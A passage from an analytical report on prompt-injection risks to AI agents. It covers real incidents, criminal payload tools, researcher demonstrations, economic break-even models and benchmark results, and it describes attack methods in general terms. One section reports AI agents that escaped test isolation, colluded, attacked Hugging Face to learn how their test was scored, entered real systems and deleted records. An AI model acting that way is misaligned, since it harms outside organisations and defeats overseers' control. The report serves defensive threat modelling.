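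*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July another security vendor, Zscaler, found live sites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. These pages show that some people want to rob agents, but neither Unit 42 nor Help Net Security's account of the Forcepoint cases reports that any agent paid.

### The theft from Grok's wallet

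The only theft with a published sum occurred on May 4, 2026, when an attacker took 3 billion DRB tokens, a cryptocurrency, from a wallet linked to Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) values the tokens at $150,000 to $200,000.

The wallet belonged to Bankr, a system whose agent, Bankrbot, can transfer cryptocurrency. CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* explains that Bankr automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and that whoever controls the account controls the wallet. A public post on X could therefore lead to a payment.

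Before the theft, the wallet held a Bankr membership token. CryptoSlate found that this token had expanded the wallet's ability to make transfers. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* describes the token as a gift that the attacker used. The attacker then posted a Morse code message on X that tricked Grok and Bankrbot into sending the money. The attacker never needed the wallet's private key, the secret code that normally authorizes a transfer.

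The victim's identity is less clear. Bankr's founder said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet, that about 80 percent of the funds had come back and that the rest was in dispute. That would leave $30,000 to $40,000 missing from a wallet that no person had set up. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, lists holders of DRB tokens among those allegedly harmed.

This was a targeted attack, and Herley's model explains why the target was attractive. Anyone can look up what a cryptocurrency wallet holds, so an attacker can see its value before spending any effort, and no bank could recall the transfer. The building firm's balance, by contrast, is private, and its bank might recover a payment if somebody notices in time.

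### Attacks on coding agents

Coding agents are also attractive targets because they often have the same access to passwords and source code as the programmers who use them. On October 29, 2026, attackers placed malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in the marketplace run by Cursor, a code editor. The copies were available for about 11 hours, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the extension gathered information about the user's computer and tried to open a hidden connection to it. The extension also added a login key that would let the attackers return, according to The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026).

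Cursor traced this attack to a stolen credential for Fireworks AI, another AI company (Rojas, 2026, *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*). The attackers replaced the software around the model and did not use prompt injection, so even a model that resisted every injection would not have protected these developers. Rojas reports that up to 5,000 developers were exposed, which is a count of people at risk, not of confirmed victims or money lost.

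Another attack reported in October did rely on planted text. The security company Forever Security described a file in a Downloads folder with instructions meant to make Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, install a malicious package. In *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, Trent (2026) also warns about malicious skills, packaged instructions that an agent loads to perform a task. A deployer who checks only emails and web pages would miss both kinds of attack.

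Trent also describes Plugin4Shell, a flaw that researchers disclosed in September in four major coding agents. Marketplaces specify which reviewed version of a plugin an agent should install, but these agents never checked that the code they received matched that version. The flaw would let an attacker run code on a developer's computer without the developer clicking anything. The disclosure is not itself evidence that anyone has used the flaw in an attack.

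### Prompt injection tools for sale

Criminals have also begun to sell tools that write payloads. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes products, sold on closed forums, that generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions starting at around $150 a month. July 2026 research by Proofpoint, which sells email security, is also the basis for the warning in eSecurity Planet's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* the following month.

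One sample PDF looks like an ordinary confidentiality agreement but contains an instruction to send all spreadsheet files to the attacker. VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus programs, did not flag it. The calendar tool disguises its instructions as a meeting agenda. Some calendars add invitations automatically, so an agent may read the agenda before the user has accepted the meeting. The sample invitation also includes a command to delete the instructions afterwards, which would make the attack harder to investigate.

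With a tool like this, the person who sends the roofing-tile PDF no longer needs any skill. In the earlier example, each agent that obeyed was worth $50 to the attacker after bank reversals, so three would cover a month's subscription, but not the cost of sending the emails.

A price list is weak evidence that the attacks are profitable. The seller earns $150 whether or not any agent follows the instructions, and a criminal with a reliable way to steal from agents has good reason to keep it secret. Proofpoint calls the methods experimental and doubts that an agent would process the instruction in the sample PDF, because of where the text is in the file. It had not seen criminals use hidden text in emails regularly or on a large scale.

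### What researchers have demonstrated

Researchers have achieved much more than criminals are known to have done. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) tested the assistant of a European digital bank with more than 20 million customers. They sent €0.02 to an account and put malicious instructions in the transfer's description. When the account holder asked the assistant to show recent transactions, it retrieved the description, followed the instructions and displayed a fake request to log in again. The request was far more convincing than an ordinary phishing email because it appeared inside the bank's app and could mention real transactions.

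This was a controlled test, and the assistant did not move any money. In a real attack, a customer would still have had to fall for the request, and the thief would then have had to get the money out. Bunq's existing prompt injection filters caught a crude payload but missed one that looked like ordinary transaction data. Bunq has since fixed the problem with help from Blue41, the security company that published the account.

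An attacker who spent €0.02 per target and gained an assumed €500 net from each success would break even with one success in about 25,000 attempts. The real cost would be higher, because the attacker would also need customers' account numbers and a bank account to send from, which investigators could trace.

Other demonstrations in 2026 reached further into agents' tools:

- PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports tests by Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine of ten leading models bypassed users' policies and lifted their spending caps.
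- In Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, four research teams broke AI agents in four ways within ten days in July. One of the targets was Anthropic's browser agent, and one attack planted false information in an agent's memory.
- Mozilla's 0DIN security programme showed that a code repository that looked clean could lead Claude Code to give an attacker control of the computer, according to eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026).

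A demonstrated attack needs to work only under conditions the researchers choose, and it does not have to be profitable. Such demonstrations show that agents are vulnerable, but a deployer cannot use them to estimate how many criminals are attempting attacks.

### Why there are so few known losses

Low returns are one possible reason. Proofpoint suspects that criminals have little incentive to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. Google makes a similar point about effort and reward, since prompt injection used to be difficult and agents often failed to carry out harmful actions reliably even when an attack got through. If this explanation is right, thieves should start with agents whose money is easiest to keep once stolen. The Grok theft and the pages Zscaler found fit that prediction, since both involved cryptocurrency. Losses from bank accounts would then stay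 low even as agents spread, as long as banks could recall most stolen payments. They would rise if deceiving people became harder or if agents began making payments that banks couldn't recall.

There was also little to steal until agents such as Muse and dots reached a mass market in the autumn of 2026. Google's last scan, in February, and the October 2025 pages used by Khodayari and colleagues both predate that. If a shortage of targets explains the low count, losses should grow with the number of agents that can spend money, and should appear first in the most popular products, where one payload reaches the most victims. Attackers should also have turned earlier to coding agents, which have had valuable access for longer, and the October attacks are consistent with that. The explanation would look wrong if tens of millions of people let agents spend money for a year or two and thefts remained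 rare.

Better models have probably prevented some losses from crude payloads, but they are the least convincing explanation for the low count as a whole. If they were the main reason, there should be many serious attempts and few successes, with losses concentrated among deployers who use small or old models. Small models did obey more often in the trials by Khodayari and colleagues, but Google and Proofpoint have seen few serious attempts of any kind. Resistance can explain that only if attackers have tested their payloads in private and given up, and the spending-cap experiment suggests that a persistent attacker would not have had to give up.

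Some attacks must also have gone undetected or unreported. If the building firm's agent paid a false invoice and archived the message, the owner might report an ordinary invoice fraud, and the bank might be unable to tell the difference. If this explanation is right, known cases, including old ones, should rise suddenly once banks and insurers start asking whether an agent made the payment. More data theft than money theft should also have stayed hidden, because owners usually notice missing money.

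Ali and Hicks report that only about 3 percent of cyber incidents become public. If the same rate held for thefts from agents, a rough calculation shows that one public case would be statistically consistent with anywhere from one theft to about 190. Even 190 would be few compared with the nearly 25,000 complaints of business email compromise that the FBI received in 2025.

Low returns and a shortage of targets together explain the record best. We can't yet tell how much each contributes, because consumer agents that can spend money have been common for only about three months. If low returns keep attackers away, the building firm stays reasonably safe while its bank can recover stolen payments. If attackers have only been waiting for more agents that can spend money, few attacks in 2026 would be weak evidence that 2027 will be safe.

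## When it is sound to assume only opportunistic attacks

A deployer can soundly assume only opportunistic attacks if it can show that singling out its agent would cost an attacker more than the attack would earn, and that nobody has another reason to target it. The evidence has to come from the deployment itself, because a few months without targeted attacks don't show that the next year will be free of them.

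### Six conditions and the signs that they have failed

1. One successful attack can take only a little. Few thieves will spend hours on a victim who can yield $100. The limit has to cover the total over time, because an agent that obeyed a payload on Monday will probably obey it again on Tuesday. Data and logins count as well as money. The condition has failed when someone raises the spending limit, connects a second account or gives the agent access to customers' records.

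2. Outsiders cannot see what the agent could yield. An attacker who can't pick out the worthwhile targets has to pay for attacks on the others. Herley points out that defenders can observe whatever attackers can observe, so the building firm can look itself up. The condition has failed if a stranger could learn from the firm's website or its automated replies that an agent pays the bills.

3. Someone can undo the agent's actions before the attacker cashes out. A bank may recover a transfer that the firm reports the same day, but nobody can recall a stolen customer list. The condition has failed if the firm checks its payments once a month and a thief can move the money on within a day.

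4. Attacking this deployment takes effort that the attacker can't reuse. Someone who has to learn how one firm's custom-built agent works must recover the whole cost from that firm. The sign of failure is a standard product on its default settings, since anyone can buy the same product and rehearse.

5. Nobody has a non-financial reason to attack. Someone who wants revenge or secrets may carry on long after a thief would have given up. The warning signs are often events in ordinary life, such as a dismissal, a lawsuit, a divorce or a contract with the army.

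6. The other conditions will last as long as the deployment. An agent that a firm installs today may still be running in three years, when attacks cost less and the agent can do more. If nobody has set a date for checking again, the deployer has no grounds for relying on this one.

The conditions on loss, visibility, reversal and effort all affect the attacker's profit, so a strong one can make up for a weak one. An attempt costs about $25 at the price one criminal paid in September. Banks froze 58 percent of the money in the cases that reached the FBI's recovery team. If they do the same here, and the building firm's agent can pay out at most $500 before someone checks, the thief keeps $210 on average from a successful attempt. The attack is then profitable only if at least one attempt in eight succeeds. If the agent can pay out $200,000, one success in 3,360 attempts is enough to break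 even. The $500 limit would protect the firm fairly well even if its website named the agent. However, no spending limit will stop a former employee who wants to delete the firm's files.

### How an agent differs from a human victim

A thief who has tricked a bookkeeper out of a banking password still has to log in from an unfamiliar computer, get past the bank's checks and set up the payment. An agent that obeys a malicious payload does this work for the thief, using the customer's usual computer and login. The thief therefore has less to do and is less likely to be noticed, but still needs an account to receive the money.

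People also become harder to fool when someone keeps trying. A bookkeeper who has turned away three false invoices will be suspicious of the fourth and may warn a colleague, but an agent that starts each task afresh reads the three-hundredth as if it were the first. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition, run by the security company Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models of 2025. Between 0.5 and 8.5 percent of attempts succeeded, depending on the model, and successes against each model kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts. This shows that persistent attackers kept finding new ways in, though not that sending the same message again would work, because participants changed their payloads as they learned.

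In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent's final reply also gave no hint of it. One payload made an email assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A bookkeeper who has second thoughts about a payment after an hour can call the bank, but the owner of a compromised agent may read a normal-looking report and do nothing until the supplier complains. By then, the bank may be unable to recover the money.

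Agents have some advantages over people. Software can block a sender after three suspicious messages and record every action, and the developer can fix a weakness in all copies on the same day. But the blocking and the records help only if the deployer sets up the block and reads the records.

### A $50,000 payload and ten million copies

Popular agents fail the effort condition, because a payload that exploits a shared weakness can work against every copy. An attacker who spends $50,000 on a payload for an agent with 10 million copies in use has spent half a cent per copy:

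$50,000 / 10,000,000 = $0.005

If each copy that obeys brings in $50 after bank reversals, as in the roofing-tile example, the attacker breaks even when one copy in 10,000 obeys. A payload for a less common product has to work much more often.

| Copies the payload can reach | Cost per copy | Share that must obey to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000,000 | $0.005 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | $0.05 | 1 in 1,000 |
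| 100,000 | $0.50 | 1 in 100 |
| 1,000 | $50 | All of them |

Delivery adds little to the cost. At the pharmacy spammer's break-even cost, sending 10 million emails would cost $80. Even if only one email in a hundred reached an agent, reaching all 10 million copies would cost about $8,000.

Attackers also have more reason to pay for skilled work when a product is popular. Suppose each successful attack earns $50. A crude payload costs $1,000 and works on one copy in a million, while a refined one costs $50,000 and works on one in a thousand. Against 10 million copies, the crude payload earns $500, half its cost, and the refined one earns $500,000. Against a product with only 10,000 copies, the refined payload would earn just $500, so it would not be worth writing.

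A deployer who uses a popular agent should therefore assume that opportunistic attackers are skilled and adaptive. They can subscribe to the product, test their attacks on it in private and revise the payload whenever the developer blocks it. Spread over ten million copies, a $5,000 revision adds a twentieth of a cent to each. The building firm may still be one address among millions that nobody singled out, but the message it receives may be as good as one written for a bank.

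The competition suggests that $50,000 would buy a lot of attacks. Its prize pool was $40,000, or about $4.60 for each of the 8,648 successes. Real attacks would cost more, because participants could see the agent's whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Many of them presumably also took part for the challenge, doing work that a criminal would have to pay for.

Dziemian and colleagues also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked between 44 and 81 percent of the time on the others. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. A well-funded attacker would therefore gain most from practising on the most resistant model, because an attack that works there will probably work on rival models too. One template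 worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Participants could reuse ideas across models, which may exaggerate the overlap, but criminals can do the same. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition in which a single injection made five older models break the rules in between 33 and 58 percent of test cases.

Choosing an obscure agent may help less than the table suggests, because many developers train their models on the outputs of a few leading ones (distillation), and these models may share weaknesses. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measure how much weakness a group of models shares. Their score is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together beat a given share of the group, divided by the number of models, so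 a lower score means more shared weakness. If a single attack beats 17 models out of 20, the score at 85 percent coverage is 0.05. If each of the 17 needs its own attack, the score is 0.85.

In a test with 20 small models that read handwritten digits, training all of them on one teacher model's answers substantially reduced the number of attacks needed to beat 85 percent of them. The success rate of attacks on individual models hardly changed, so a developer who tested only its own model would have missed the effect. Groups of language models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and from a Claude Opus model also scored lower than the groups they came from. The method assumes an attacker with full access to every model's internals, which outsiders have only for open-weight models. It is therefore a better measure of how much weakness the models share than of how easily a criminal could exploit it.

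### Attackers who do not need a profit

Herley observes that attackers who aren't after money often succeed as soon as they get in, because they have nothing to cash out. He mentions a journalist whose attackers worked for several hours, got into his Twitter and iTunes accounts, and wiped several of his devices. Herley doubts they could have made much money from this access. The journalist lost no money directly, but he lost his files, which no bank could have restored.

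States are the extreme case. Carlini and colleagues thought in 2025 that language models would add little to what states could do, since states already had the resources they needed. They may still use AI where it is convenient. In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which Chinese attackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code. The security blog mbgsec (2025) accepted that such tools help attackers find their way around a network and analyse what they steal, but called the campaign noisy and questioned why Chinese attackers hadn't used Chinese models. It also complained that Anthropic had not published the technical data others would need to investigate. One thinly documented campaign is weak evidence of how states use AI, but it is clear enough that states attack for reasons other than money. A building firm that holds the floor plans of a military base may be worth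 more to a foreign government than its bank balance suggests.

A rival company can profit from an attack without taking money from the victim's account. If seeing the building firm's bid would raise a competitor's chance of winning a contract by 25 percentage points, and the contract would earn $40,000, the bid is worth $10,000 to that competitor but almost nothing to an ordinary thief. The competitor also knows whom to attack, so the firm isn't protected by the fact that worthwhile targets are rare.

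Ideologues may attack everyone at once. On May 25, 2026, the maintainer of jqwik, a Java testing library, released a version that printed an instruction telling coding agents to delete jqwik's tests and code. The program then erased the line from the terminal, so a person watching wouldn't see it but an agent reading the saved output would. According to *protestware for coding agents* (2026), the maintainer, whom TechSpot identifies as Johannes Link, considers generative AI unethical and described the line as "openly communicated resistance". His release notes discouraged using the library with coding agents, but one user who installed the update automatically noticed the line only two days after its release.

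This attack was opportunistic and had no financial motive. It cost almost nothing, and a short English sentence from a project's legitimate maintainer gave security scanners nothing to flag. *protestware for coding agents* mentions no project that lost code this way, and backups would limit the damage. But a deployer who considers only attackers who seek profit would not have expected it.

An abusive partner can misuse an agent without technical skill or a malicious payload. *Towards On-Device Evidence Gathering for Intimate Partner Infiltration* (2025) assumes that an abuser can already unlock the victim's phone and has limited technical ability. *Abusing the Internet of Medical Things* (2026) reviews earlier research describing abusers who legally own the victim's devices or accounts, force the victim to share passwords, and use heating apps or banking services to control the victim. These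 abusers use the ordinary interface, which is one reason mainstream threat models may omit them. A personal agent that reads email and makes purchases would let such an abuser ask where the victim has been and what they have bought. Resistance to prompt injection would not prevent this, because the agent would treat the abuser's requests as the user's.

Insiders have a similar advantage at work. The building firm's bookkeeper knows which suppliers are due for payment, how much the agent can spend and when the owner is on holiday. An outsider would have to spend time or money learning these things, or guess. An insider may be after money or revenge, and in either case can easily see the target's value.

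A small deployer can sometimes be fairly confident that nobody holds a grudge against it, but the developer of a consumer agent cannot assume that nobody holds a grudge against any of its users. If only one user in 10,000 has an abusive partner, a stalker or a vindictive colleague who would misuse the agent, a product with 10 million users has 1,000 such users.

### AI agents that attacked outside systems

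In 2026 some attackers were AI agents working on tasks they had been given. During a cybersecurity test at OpenAI in July, agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI models independently, found that the agents' main aim was to learn how the test was scored. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but took part anyway. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, which a profit-seeking criminal would not do for strangers.

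Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 test runs in July and found three incidents in which its models had entered real organizations' systems. Its September assessment added a fourth. In all four, the model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. One model attacked a real company because the company had the same name as the fictional target, then downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic attributed the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning about whether the surroundings were real, and found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a separate incident in which the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given a Claude model internet access and the model took unauthorized actions there.

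Herley's calculations do little to explain how these victims were chosen. The company with the unlucky name offered no profit, and neither did the small German wiki described in Townsend's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (2026). OpenAI agents made 15,000 to 18,000 edits to the wiki over three months and evaded its moderation. Such an agent picks whatever seems useful for its task and within reach, so spending limits and bank recalls don't make a victim less attractive to it.

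Most deployers, including the building firm, need no separate defence against incidents like the Anthropic and UK ones until they become common. Those incidents happened in cybersecurity tests with normal safeguards removed, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. That is the developer's own judgement, and its newer models still took harmful actions in roughly 30 percent of simulated repeats of the worst incident, compared with about 80 percent for the model involved. Defences against a skilled opportunistic attacker also cover some of the same routes. The Hugging Face attack, for example, began with login details that an agent found exposed on the internet.

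### What over-defending costs

The best argument for assuming only opportunistic attacks is that preparing for targeted ones burdens deployers every day, whether or not anybody attacks. Effort is also limited, so a firm that spends its security budget preparing for a spy agency may never start checking its payments each evening.

The cost of confirmations adds up quickly in a mass product. Suppose 10 million users each confirm one purchase a week, and each confirmation takes ten seconds. That comes to 1.4 million hours a year, worth $10.5 million at the US minimum wage. If a typical theft would take $200, about the average purchase on Meta's Muse, the check has to prevent roughly 52,000 thefts a year to pay for itself, or one for every 190 users. No publicly reported number of thefts comes close to that. OpenAI still requires a check on every purchase, and it may be right to, because one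 large theft can cost far more than $200 and frightened customers may leave.

Extra caution can also make an agent worse at its job. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that whether an agent should act on a message depends on its context, and that an attacker can always build a context in which a forbidden action looks legitimate. A defender who tightens the rules enough to stop such attacks will also block some legitimate actions. For instance, suppliers do change banks, and if the building firm's agent ignores every email about new account details, it will eventually send a real payment to a closed account.

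This argument only partly supports assuming opportunistic attacks. If better filters can't keep out a determined attacker, a deployer who expects one should limit what the agent can do instead of relying on filters. When a limit adds little burden, as with a cap on daily spending, concern about over-defending is little reason to leave it out.

### Why past costs are a poor guide

The best argument against assuming only opportunistic attacks is that the assumption depends on what attacks used to cost. Carlini and colleagues predicted that attacks would become cheap, and as that happens, people who were safe because attacks were expensive will stop being safe. If a deployer has gone years without a targeted attack, that record reflects the decisions of criminals who had to do most of the work themselves.

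The change may also be hard to foresee, because the first firms to learn that their category of victim has become profitable learn it by losing money. By then a deployer may have built its business around an agent with broad permissions that are hard to revoke.

How long the assumption lasts can be estimated roughly. If an attempt costs C, succeeds with probability *p* and then brings in G before the cost of the attempt, attacks become profitable when C falls below *p*G. If C halves every *h* months, that happens after

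*h* × log₂(C / *p*G) months

If C is $25, the chance of success is one in 100 and the take is $200, then *p*G is $2, and the cost has to halve about 3.6 times to fall that far. If it halves every six months, the assumption lasts about 22 months. The price of a given level of AI ability has sometimes fallen much faster. GPT-4o mini appeared about 16 months after GPT-4 at less than a hundredth of the price, so the price halved about every two and a half months. At that rate, the assumption lasts about nine months. These estimates are probably too short, since the attacker's own time and the fees of money mules don't fall with the price of a model.

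By the same formula, a firm that would yield a tenth as much to an attacker has only another 3.3 halvings of the attack cost before it becomes profitable to attack, or about 20 months if the cost halves every six months.

### How far to rely on each condition

The limit on losses deserves the most trust because the deployer sets it. It also remains useful as attacks get cheaper. Even at 50 cents an attempt and one success in 100, an attacker needs to take more than $50 per success to profit. But the agent must not be able to change the limit, and a limit is much harder to set on data than on money.

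Among the reasons to assume only opportunistic attacks, an agent's invisibility deserves the least weight. Many agents answer messages from strangers, so an attacker can write to 100,000 addresses and learn from the replies which ones belong to an agent. Attackers can also use cheap models to read every firm's website and reviews for signs of an agent. The building firm should keep quiet about its agent, but it shouldn't count on staying unnoticed.

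A firm can reliably reverse ordinary bank transfers if someone checks the account every day, using the bank's own records instead of the agent's summary. It can't reverse cryptocurrency transfers or leaks of confidential data. It can recover deleted files only if it has backups that the agent can't reach.

The separate effort needed to attack each custom-built agent still protects it, though less each year, because AI can now do much of the research on a victim. Users of popular agents should assume that attackers can already reach them without that separate effort, and plan for skilled, adaptive attackers who don't know who their victims are.

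Operators have to judge whether anyone has a non-financial motive to attack them, because nobody can prove that they have no enemies. A small firm with no secrets and no disputes can reasonably assume that it has none worth planning for, but a newspaper, a political campaign, a defence supplier or the developer of a mass-market agent cannot. A known enemy is one reason to ask whether a deployment needs protection that holds against any attacker.

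It is safest to give the assumption an expiry date. Six months is reasonable, because open-weight models catch up with the cyber abilities of the best closed models in about that time. Some events should prompt an earlier review, such as a new payment method, a higher spending limit, a bitter dispute, or the first confirmed thefts from other users of the same agent. A sudden rise in the product's popularity should too, because it makes every copy a better target even if its owner has changed nothing.

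## How to test an agent against the attacker assumed

Once a deployer has decided which attackers to plan for, it can hire someone to attack the agent as they would. The tester needs roughly the skill, knowledge, time and money that the assumed attacker would have. A tester with less will make the agent look safer than it is, while one with far more may lead the deployer to pay for protection it doesn't need.

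| Attacker assumed | What the tester does | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic, copying known payloads | Sends a fixed set of published payloads | Share that succeed |
| Opportunistic and skilled | Refines a payload on a private copy of the product, then sends it unchanged to the real deployment | Cost of writing the payload, and share of copies that obey it |
| Targeted | Studies this deployment and revises the payload after each failure, up to a stated budget | Cost of the first success |

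Users of popular agents should expect skilled opportunistic attackers, so testing with old payloads is not enough. A tester working for the building firm would subscribe to the same product, refine the roofing-tile PDF in their own account until it worked, and then email it to the firm.

Test results can also inform a wider threat model. Van hamme and colleagues suggest that such data could improve the expert judgements behind their risk ratings.

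### Twelve defences that had passed fixed tests

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) show in *The Attacker Moves Second* how misleading a fixed test can be. They attacked 12 published defences, using methods tailored to each. Some of the defences were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop jailbreaks, in which users try to get forbidden material out of a model. Most had reported attack success rates near zero. Under the tailored attacks, the success rate rose above 90 percent for most of the 12.

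Every attack ran in a loop in which the attacker proposed some text, scored how close it came to working, and used the best candidates to write new ones. In one version, a language model rewrote earlier attempts after seeing how the target had responded. In another, reinforcement learning adjusted the attacking model to favour wording that had scored well. A third used the target model's internal calculations to choose which words to change. The researchers also ran a contest in which more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

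| Type of defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Marks off parts of the input, repeats the user's request, or adds protective wording | Over 95% |
| Training | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filtering | Uses a separate model to flag suspicious text | 71% for one filter, over 90% for three |
| Secret knowledge | Runs a hidden check that the attacker is not supposed to know about | 76% to 95% for one; the other failed in every case |

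Fixed attacks succeeded against the prompting defences as little as 1 percent of the time. One of these defences repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model does not forget it. The adaptive attack got past this defence by presenting the malicious task as something the agent had to do before it could carry out the request. Another payload got past a filter by stating that company policy required deleting a tracking file whenever someone rescheduled a meeting. It looked like an ordinary office note, as did the hidden paragraph about the timber supplier's new bank.

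On a selected set of scenarios, the contestants together succeeded in every one, while the automated search succeeded in 69 percent. Contestants beat all 40 challenges in the contest, at an average of $500 in prizes per challenge.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not what that would cost. Their results are therefore strong evidence about attackers who won't give up, but weaker evidence about criminals who have to make a profit. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can stop some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. If a deployer faces only copied payloads, the low attack success rate from a fixed test may be about right.

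### Injection results for leading models in late 2026

Models have become much more resistant since then. In September 2026 Anthropic published results for Claude Fable 5.1 on a benchmark that Gray Swan built from 1,804 attacks submitted to its public contests. Attacks succeeded 0.1 percent of the time with a single attempt and 1.0 percent with 15. With 15 attempts, the rate was 9.2 percent for the best rival model and between 24 and 53 percent for most rivals.

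These were fixed attacks. Anthropic also reports a test with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that had trained on the same 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. Shade made 200 attempts at each scenario.

| Model | Fixed attacks: success within 15 attempts | Shade: scenarios broken within 200 attempts | Shade, with injection detectors switched on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
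| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | 31 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 did best against the fixed attacks but worse than Opus 5 against Shade. The fixed benchmark covers more than coding, but on its coding scenarios alone Fable 5.1 did even better, at 0.3 percent. A deployer who chose between these models on the fixed results might pick the one that is weaker against a persistent attacker.

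Anthropic says Shade has advantages most criminals lack, because it practises on the test scenarios and nobody blocks it after a hundred failures. Someone attacking a popular product can get much the same advantages by practising on a private copy. The detectors reduced the share of successful attempts against Fable 5.1 by 78 percent, but they reduced the number of scenarios broken by only 42 percent, because an attacker with 200 attempts needs only one to succeed.

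Fixed benchmarks also go out of date. When Opus 5 came out, the attack success rate against it after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark was 2.0 percent, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The September figure was 4.8 percent. By then Anthropic had added 670 newer attacks to its report, which probably explains most of the rise.

*FrontierBreach*, a November benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, ranks the developers differently. It hides attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. The attacks succeeded in 2.4 percent of tests on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6 percent on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 10.0 percent on Claude Fable 5.2 and 15.2 percent on Meta's Muse Wonder. The margins of error are about four percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, so the gap between those two may be due to chance. Newer models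 were not always safer. Attacks succeeded in 50 percent of tests on Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, compared with 31 percent on Kimi K3.

In OpenAI's own October tests, GPT-6 Sol's resistance to indirect injection was 97.13 percent, a failure rate of nearly 3 percent (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). This result can't be compared directly with the other figures because each organization used its own attacks and scenarios. These figures can help a deployer rule out a weak model, but they don't measure how often attacks would succeed against an agent that reads one building firm's email.

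### What repetition does to a success rate

If attempts are independent, an attack that succeeds 1 percent of the time has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The general formula is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, where *p* is the success rate per attempt and *k* is the number of attempts.

Gray Swan's results for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, show how far real attacks differ from the formula. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports the measured rates.

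| Attempts | Measured success | Formula with *p* = 4.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

The formula works fairly well for ten attempts and badly for 100, probably because scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose an attempt works half the time in ten scenarios out of 100 and never works in the other 90. The average success rate is 5 percent, so the formula predicts that at least one of 100 attempts will almost always succeed. In fact, the attacker breaks the ten easy scenarios within a few attempts and never breaks the rest. The Shade results show the same pattern. More than 9 percent of Shade's attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, yet all 200 attempts failed in nine of the 40 scenarios.

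A deployer should therefore ask a tester for the attack success rate after one, ten and 100 attempts, and for a list of the scenarios where the attack succeeded. A low average across 40 scenarios won't help the building firm if paying invoices is among those that are easy to attack.

### What a test with no successes can show

A test in which every attack fails does not put the success rate at zero. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three: after *n* independent trials without a success, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 percent confidence. To derive it, find the rate at which *n* failures in a row would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

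(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The Decoder reports that no attack worked against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. By the rule of three, the true success rate could be up to 2.3 percent. At that rate, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in 30 independent attempts.

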